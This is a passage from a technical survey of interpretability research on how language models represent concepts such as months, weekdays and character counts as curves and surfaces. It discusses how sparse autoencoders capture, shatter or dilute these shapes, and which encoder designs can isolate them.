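In this example, the circle accounts for 44% of the variation between months, and the waves with two cycles account for another 22%. In the full space, neighbouring months are 60 degrees apart, because their dot product is 0.5. The faster waves bend the circle out of its plane into a saddle shape, which Karkada and colleagues found in real embeddings and compared to a Pringle.

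Symmetry alone is enough to produce the waves, but the once-a-year wave is the strongest because the correlation between months falls steadily as the distance between them grows. If months half a year apart occurred together most often, a faster wave could be the strongest, and January and July would then sit at the same point on the circle.

Other concepts have different shapes for the same reason. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve with ripples. For places on a map, such as US states, the leading components vary slowly from one side of the country to the other. This also explains why a linear probe can often recover a year or a location from a model's activations. The probe can add up waves to approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series, and its error falls as it adds more waves.

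The shapes found in Gemma 2 2B were close to the predictions, although the proofs cover only word embeddings. There were some exceptions. Gemma splits years into digits, so it represents 1735 and 1835 similarly regardless of what happened in those years. Its largest component for US states mainly separated one-token names from two-token names, and the researchers left it out of the comparison. "May" lay off the circle of months when they gave the model the word alone, presumably because it is also a verb. It moved back towards the circle when the prompt said that the word was a month, an effect of context that a fixed table of word pairs can't capture.

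### When the months never occur together

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on months occurring together by setting every entry for a pair of months in the matrix to zero, as if the months were unrelated. With 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the embeddings still put the months on a circle in the right order.

The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". The time of year affects many words like this, so removing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely changes the overall pattern. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

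This partly answers the objection in Apollo Research's post that a large table of correlations might not count as an explanation. The 66 correlations between different months reduce to six, one for each distance, and a simple curve describes those six well. The same approach may work for other concepts with a natural scale or map. But Karkada and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover hierarchies, such as kinds of animal, so different parts of a dictionary may still need different explanations.

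In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give a more general account of how a model might represent one feature as a curve or surface. They argue that the cosine similarity of two points on that curve or surface can encode the length of the shortest path along it from one to the other.

### Presence and value

Text statistics can't explain every circle. Small networks trained on addition that wraps around, for example from 112 back to 0, also arrange the numbers in circles, even though every pair of numbers occurs together equally often. Prieto and colleagues explain the difference between these circles and the ones that come from text statistics by distinguishing two kinds of feature.

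A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat". A linear classifier can detect it, and the task doesn't require the feature for "cat" to lie at any particular angle to the one for "dog". Any pattern among such features comes from their correlations and from a shortage of dimensions. A value-coding feature records a quantity that a linear probe can read as a number, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle. Plotting cities along value-coding features for latitude and longitude produces a map, even if the model has plenty of dimensions and no two cities are correlated.

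To test this, Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which of eight compass directions one US city lies from another. They used 1,000 cities and showed each pair at most once, so co-occurrence gave no clue to the map. A probe trained on some of the cities could still place the others almost perfectly. They then identified the subspace that encodes the coordinates, along with the corresponding subspace in a network for clock-face addition, and tested each network with only that subspace or without it:

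| Task | Accuracy, full network | Only the value subspace | Without the value subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions between cities | 98% | 93% | 22% |
| Clock-face addition | 100% | 94% | 3% |

In both networks, the value subspace made up less than a tenth of the dimensions. These interventions show that the networks compute with the coordinates and waves, which a plot of the map or circle could not show.

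Prieto and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two kinds of structure by checking whether an arrangement matches the words' co-occurrence. This works in small networks whose training data the researchers control, but it is less decisive for ordinary text. Nearby cities often appear in the same passages, so those correlations could produce a map of the cities, but a model might also use the map's coordinates to answer questions about geography. A match with co-occurrence shows that the text could have produced the map, but not whether the model uses it as a map.

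The distinction also matters for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that each feature has its own direction. A circle of months can be consistent with this hypothesis, since the bag-of-words model produced one by compressing twelve ordinary features. Value-coding features fit it less well, because making them stronger changes their meaning. For example, doubling the part of an activation that stands for a cosine of 0.8 gives 1.6, which isn't the cosine of any angle.

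### Structure in the text and structure the model uses

If the statistics of the text determine an arrangement, it should appear in any model that learns from similar text and has to compress it. Finding the same circle or cluster in two models therefore shows that it isn't an accident of either one, but is little evidence of how they work. Word embeddings would be a useful baseline for such comparisons, because they contain the circle of months but don't use it to compute anything.

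The circle is still real in the sense that the model learned it and it isn't an artifact of the fitting method. But later layers don't always use it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents the months on a circle but works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, which it then converts to February.

The shape also does not show why features share a subspace. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental sharing, where a model packs unrelated features together to save space, from structural sharing, where the arrangement reflects how the concepts are related. Their example of structural sharing is a model that places "rock", "paper" and "scissors" at the corners of a triangle, but three unrelated features form the same triangle in the toy models. A sparse autoencoder could return the same three directions in both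 cases, and in the structural case a list of three separate latents would leave out the relation between them.

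## Concepts that occupy curves and surfaces

If the months form a single unit in a model, that unit takes up at least a plane, but a sparse autoencoder can only return individual directions within that plane. Any two unrelated directions also span a plane, so not every plane is a feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a test to distinguish planes that are single features from planes spanned by unrelated directions.

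They treat a feature as a function that assigns a point, in a space of one or more dimensions, to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift that space so that its coordinates divide into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions. One is that $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, as Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude might be for place names. The other is that the feature is a mixture, in which $b$ is exactly zero on some inputs and the remaining inputs lie elsewhere:

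$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

Here $w$ is the share of inputs in the first group, and $\delta(b)$ puts every input in that group at $b = 0$. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own axis and only one axis could be active at a time. A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible.

A continuous circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates depend on each other however we rotate it, because a point at the far right must be at middle height. A straight line crosses the circle at two points at most, so no sizeable share of the data can have $b = 0$. But if the days of the week are seven exact points on a circle, they are a mixture under a strict reading of the definition, because a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two-sevenths of the data and misses the other five days.

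Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replace the two conditions with scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line.

They searched for irreducible features by clustering an autoencoder's decoder directions by cosine similarity and reconstructing activations from one cluster at a time. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 clusters on a combination of the two scores. In Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months. The circles appear in the second and third principal components. The first component tracks how strongly the concept is present, so the full shape is closer to a cone. They found few other shapes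 they could interpret, and they didn't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

### Calendar arithmetic

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues tested three models on problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only 8 and 10, about as many as it would have by guessing.

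In Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted a plane in which the days lie on a circle. They moved an activation's point in that plane to a different day and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the problems. In the early layers, this pushed the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation did. When they placed the point elsewhere inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on its angle around the circle.

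At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane they had found by clustering latents worked nearly as well as the fitted one. Intervening on it left the original answer's score 2.01 below the new answer's on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When they reused both planes at layer 6, the gap was 2.32 for the plane from the latents, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. So clustering the latents had located something the model uses, even though no single latent corresponded to it.

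The interventions show that later layers read the day from the plane, but not how the models add. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B converts months to numbers before adding them, which suggests that a model can read the month from a circle without rotating around it to compute the answer.

### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a model does compute with the shape. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict when a line will break. It receives only tokens, so it must count the characters since the last line break, work out the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

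A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku used a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten latents tracked the number of characters so far in the current line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with six dimensions accounting for 95% of their variation. The ten latents alone reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

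The model stores the count along a curve that winds through six dimensions, although a linear probe could read the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues explain that keeping 150 counts distinguishable along a single line would require the largest activation to be far longer than the smallest. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts apart without such long activations or so many dimensions.

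The curve also lets the model compare two numbers by rotation. Line widths lie on a second curve, which is only weakly aligned with the first in the residual stream, with cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. One attention head's weights rotate the curves so that each character count lines up almost exactly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. Other heads use different offsets, and their combined output indicates how many characters remain. A single head couldn't do this. One of them, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

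Ablating the six-dimensional subspace made predictions much worse only where a line break came next. Replacing the activation with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also predicted that the string "@@", which marks positions in files that list code changes, would interfere with the attention heads that count. When they inserted it into ordinary text, the model failed to predict the line break, whereas most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

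Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two correct descriptions of the same object. They used the latents to find it, after an attempt with probes alone had gone badly. But describing the computation in terms of latents takes many small interactions, while describing it in terms of the curve takes only one rotation. They call this added complexity a "complexity tax".

### Seven local latents or four shared ones

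Two very different dictionaries can represent the same shape. Suppose the seven days of the week lie at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees. One dictionary has a latent pointing at each day, so it represents each day with one latent at strength 1. The other has four latents, which point east, north, west and south. It needs opposite pairs because a latent can't have a negative strength.

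| Day | Angle | East | North | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 103° | 0 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Thursday | 154° | 0 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Friday | 206° | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every day exactly. The seven local latents are easy to label. The four shared ones are harder because "north", for example, is active from Tuesday to Thursday at varying strengths. The L1 penalty averages 1 for the local latents and 1.27 for the shared ones, so training favours the local latents if the dictionary is large enough to include all seven.

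On a continuous circle, the saving never quite runs out. With $n$ evenly spaced latents, a point halfway between two neighbours needs both, and their strengths add up to

$$\frac{1}{\cos(180°/n)}$$

When an autoencoder's latents are unit vectors spaced evenly around a unit circle, reconstructing a point midway between two neighbours takes activations that sum to 1.41 with 4 latents, 1.08 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders of these three sizes on a circle and found that they lowered their loss by covering it more finely.

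A common curve could take up latents that would otherwise represent rare features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which the most common feature was a manifold of this kind, and the dictionary represented only 3 million features. But when the points on their shapes also varied in distance from the origin, the autoencoders used only about two latents per dimension, like the four in the table.

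The reason may be that a ReLU encoder needs a threshold to keep Monday's latent off on Tuesday, and a threshold that works for activations of length 1 fails at other lengths. If a Monday activation is twice as long as usual, the latents for Sunday and Tuesday also switch on, and the reconstruction has length 5.7 instead of 2. The four shared latents need no threshold, so they work at any length. A TopK autoencoder doesn't need one either, because it can pick the closest direction whatever the length, but Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU.

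They didn't settle whether crowding happens in real models. If many latents covered the same curve, one would expect many to have a neighbour at a very small angle, but few did in published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They looked at the exceptions in one dictionary and found that each one's nearest neighbour was dead.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, turn the choice between local and shared latents into a general theory. They assume that an activation is a sum of points, each on its own shape:

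$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Each $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a manifold, here a smooth, low-dimensional curve or surface, and $S$ is the small set of concepts present. One activation might combine a point on the weekday circle with a point on a curve for temperature. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

An autoencoder captures a manifold, in their sense, if a fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it. The group, $G$, may have no more latents than the manifold has dimensions, counting the dimensions of the flat space around it, so a circle counts as two. For every point $x$ on the manifold,

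$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in G} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows under certain conditions. If the manifold occupies $k$ dimensions, the dictionary must contain $k$ latents whose directions span exactly those dimensions. The reconstruction error must be small. And the largest absolute cosine similarity $\mu$ between any two directions in the dictionary must satisfy

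$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

The proof resembles the uniqueness results for sparse descriptions.

These conditions are hard to meet. The limit on $\mu$ is a third for a circle and about 0.09 for the six-dimensional counting curve, and it applies to the whole dictionary. The four-latent dictionary for the weekdays exceeds the limit because its east and west latents are exactly opposite. The published Mistral dictionary in the section on arrangement had clusters of latents with similarities of 0.5 or more, so the theorem would not apply to any curve in it. The theorem also assumes that the right latents already exist, and it replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure that picks latents one at a time and allows negative strengths.

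When an autoencoder gives a manifold more latents than it has dimensions, Bhalla and colleagues call the result tiling. They distinguish two forms:

- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold and hardly overlaps with the others, like the seven weekday latents.
- In dilution, several latents are active at every point, the active set changes gradually along the manifold, and no small group accounts for the whole.

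They tested the theory on artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. Each data point combined four of the shapes in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. Too few active latents led to shattering and too many to dilution, with the best capture at around four. Even then, capture can't have been complete, because four of these shapes together take up about ten dimensions on average.

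They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined nine concepts, among them temperature, colour, age and the days of the week. For each concept, they picked the most useful latents one by one and measured how much of the shape these reconstructed. The score kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies, so Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders dilute these concepts. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account from the company behind much of this work, describes a temperature curve with a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" active at one end and a latent for extreme heat active at the other.

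### Finding the latents that belong together

If a concept is spread over many latents, researchers have to find the group before they can see its shape. Clustering latents by angle, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss such a group, and would miss the triangle.

Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they are active. They record each latent as $s_i = 1$ if it is active and $-1$ if not, then fit the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets:

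$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is zero if latents $i$ and $j$ are independent once we know the state of all the others, so it is more informative than a correlation. For example, two latents might be active together only because both respond to weather reports. If a third latent detects weather reports, the coupling between the first two should be zero.

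The signs of the couplings should also distinguish the regimes. Latents that capture a manifold jointly are active together, so their couplings are positive, whereas shattered latents exclude one another and have negative couplings. Dilution gives a mixture. The signs may be less clear in practice, because even the compact weekday dictionary would have some negative couplings, since the east and west latents are never active together.

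The researchers compared five ways of grouping latents, using the three best latents for each of three concepts in Llama. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity between decoder directions did not. The test used only nine latents, though, and cosine similarity had been enough to find the weekday circle in GPT-2.

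When applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without anyone specifying these concepts in advance. It also found an unexpected group that tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The researchers call this kind of search a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the couplings less clear.

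### A ring or seven spokes

Calling the days of the week a "manifold" implies that the points between Monday and Tuesday are also meaningful. Bhalla and colleagues support this with steering. They averaged Llama's activations for each value of a concept, moved an activation in small steps from one average to the next, and recorded the probabilities of suitable next words. The probabilities changed smoothly between Wednesday and Thursday, as they did for temperature words from "freezing" to "burning".

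Smooth steering is weak evidence that a concept is continuous. The steering steps follow straight lines between averages, and a smooth change in the input can change output probabilities smoothly even if ordinary text produces nothing between those averages.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the ring of weekdays directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation around the ring at layer 2, the model's behaviour changed very little near each day and quickly in between. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother change. Small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28 least at the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Earlier work had found that models are less sensitive around activations that occur naturally, so the researchers consider the arcs between the days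 unnatural.

Engels and colleagues reported that "very early on Monday" moves Monday's point towards Sunday, and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, and neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. About 99.8% of the variation due to the hour lay outside the weekday plane. Moving the activation along the ring hardly changed the model's prediction of a train's hour, but moving it along the part of the early-to-late shift outside the ring changed the prediction by one or two hours.

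Sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps either. They mostly moved the activation along the spokes rather than between them. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text, the weekdays formed seven clusters. Context shifted these clusters as a group but didn't rotate them around the ring.

This doesn't undermine the arithmetic results, which depend only on the seven points. But seven spokes are a mixture by the strict definition, since a line along Monday's spoke contains all the Mondays and nothing else. The best-known example of an irreducible feature may therefore be a reducible one with an unusual arrangement. Prieto and colleagues had already produced a circle of months from twelve separate word features.

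*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also argues that single latents are the units and that the curve is a pattern in their use. It takes twelve month-related latents from a dictionary of about 131,000 and plots only how active they are, ignoring their directions. Curved structure still appears, so it must come from which latents are active together. However, the authors chose the groups by inspection, and latents that tile a real curve would also be active together with their neighbours, so the plot fits both accounts.

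The counting curve is harder to explain as an arrangement of separate features. Its latents overlap heavily, probes confuse counts about five characters apart, and the attention heads rotate the whole curve at once. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports a spherical surface on which models represent stars and constellations by their position in the night sky. It is still unclear whether such shapes are typical. Bhalla and colleagues say that their use of the word "manifold" is partly hopeful, and that they adopt its strict mathematical meaning as a working assumption.

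### Which earlier failures curvature explains

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved geometry explains why sparse autoencoder dictionaries change between training runs, why steering with single latents is brittle, and why labels are often poor. This explanation is right for some cases of each problem.

As with the time of day, retraining can return different directions for the same circle. Bhalla and colleagues found support for this when they compared different autoencoders on Llama. The decoder directions matched poorly, but the activations on points from a given manifold matched well. Matching activations is a fairly easy test to pass, because any dictionary that reconstructs the points well has to preserve their arrangement somehow.

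Other evidence suggests that curves cause only part of the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues produced unstable latents from twenty separate features crowded into one plane, with no curve involved. In GPT-2, many of the unstable latents they found respond to spellings such as "cran", which don't obviously belong to a continuous quantity. On the same layer, ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents. If the features lay on a perfectly even circle, that penalty would be the same for every rotation of the dictionary, so it couldn't have made the runs agree. However, the ReLU autoencoders explained less of the variance, so they may have left out some of the curved structure.

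The weekday circle shows a problem with steering by adding a single direction. If an activation starts at Monday and we add Tuesday's direction at strength 1, it ends up halfway between the two days and 1.8 times its normal length. Getting within five degrees of Tuesday takes a strength of about eight, which makes the activation about nine times its normal length. Moving the activation along the circle avoids this, but we need to know where the circle lies to do it.

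The best-documented steering failures involve concepts that are not known to lie on a curve. In Gemma, the latent for unknown names had little effect at natural strengths, and the distinction between known and unknown names is not an obvious candidate for a circular representation. In *AxBench*, the difference between two average activations, which is also a straight direction, steered better than latents did. When Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to concepts more carefully, some steered well without any change in geometry. Choosing the wrong latent probably explains at least as much of the steering failure as curvature does.

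A latent is hard to label well when it covers only part of a longer scale. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of latents that were vaguely about line breaks. The researchers couldn't tell these latents apart by reading examples, only by plotting them against the character count. This labeling problem doesn't explain why the latent for words starting with S fails on "short", which is due to the sparsity penalty, or why labels score well in random transformers.

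Curvature might also cause some of the reconstruction error that persists in larger dictionaries and that Engels, Smith and Tegmark couldn't predict linearly. The kinks in the reconstructed counting curve are an example of error from curvature, but nobody has shown how much of the total error such kinks make up.

### What each encoder can pick out

An autoencoder with enough latents may still be unable to isolate a concept because of how its encoder works. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the common encoders all apply a linear map to the activation and then move the result to the nearest point in an allowed set. For ReLU, this set contains all vectors without negative entries. TopK also allows at most $k$ nonzero entries.

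The choice of activation function limits where a latent can be active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat cut separates that concept from everything else. It can isolate each day of the week on the ring, because a straight line can cut off any one corner of a heptagon. But any line that cuts off a cluster in the middle of the ring also cuts off some of the days, so the latent could not isolate that cluster. TopK latents compete with one another, which gives their regions more flexible shapes, but they separate concepts mainly by angle. TopK also gives every activation the same number of latents, however many dimensions its concepts need.

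Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on artificial clusters. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders had latents that matched a linearly separable cluster perfectly (an F1 score of 1), but no latent scored above 0.5 on a cluster that no line could separate. A second test used five clusters that ranged from 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other designs used more latents for the larger clusters.

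They conclude that an autoencoder determines which concepts can be seen at all, but their tests support a narrower claim, that it determines which concepts a *single* latent can isolate. A group of latents may still carry the information. When Bhalla and colleagues compared designs on the weekdays in Llama, every design had latents that picked out particular days, but the shape of the boundaries between them differed.

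Hindupur and colleagues also built an autoencoder, SpaDE, with fewer of these limits. It gives each latent a prototype, which is a point rather than a direction, and activates the latents whose prototypes are nearest:

$$z_i = \text{Sparsemax}_i\big(-\lambda \lVert x - w_j \rVert^2\big)_{j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the prototype of latent $j$, and sparsemax turns the scores into strengths that add up to 1, most of them zero. SpaDE isolated both kinds of cluster perfectly. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, it had latents that matched parts of speech.

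Bhalla and colleagues prove that when several concepts are present at once, a prototype close to the activations must stand for a whole combination of them, such as a particular day with a particular colour. Seven days and seven colours would therefore need 49 prototypes but only 14 directions. In Llama, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, compared with roughly 85% or more for the standard designs. Hindupur and colleagues had tested SpaDE on concepts that exclude one another, and they don't present it as the best choice in general.

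*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* still reconstructs each activation as a sum, but replaces each decoder direction with a learned subspace. The autoencoder selects a few whole subspaces for each activation, and a penalty during training adjusts how many dimensions each one has. A circle could then be one item in the dictionary instead of a family of split latents. Goodfire says it is also developing designs for finding manifolds. A dictionary of subspaces would still need the same tests as an ordinary one, because it would return subspaces whatever the model contained.
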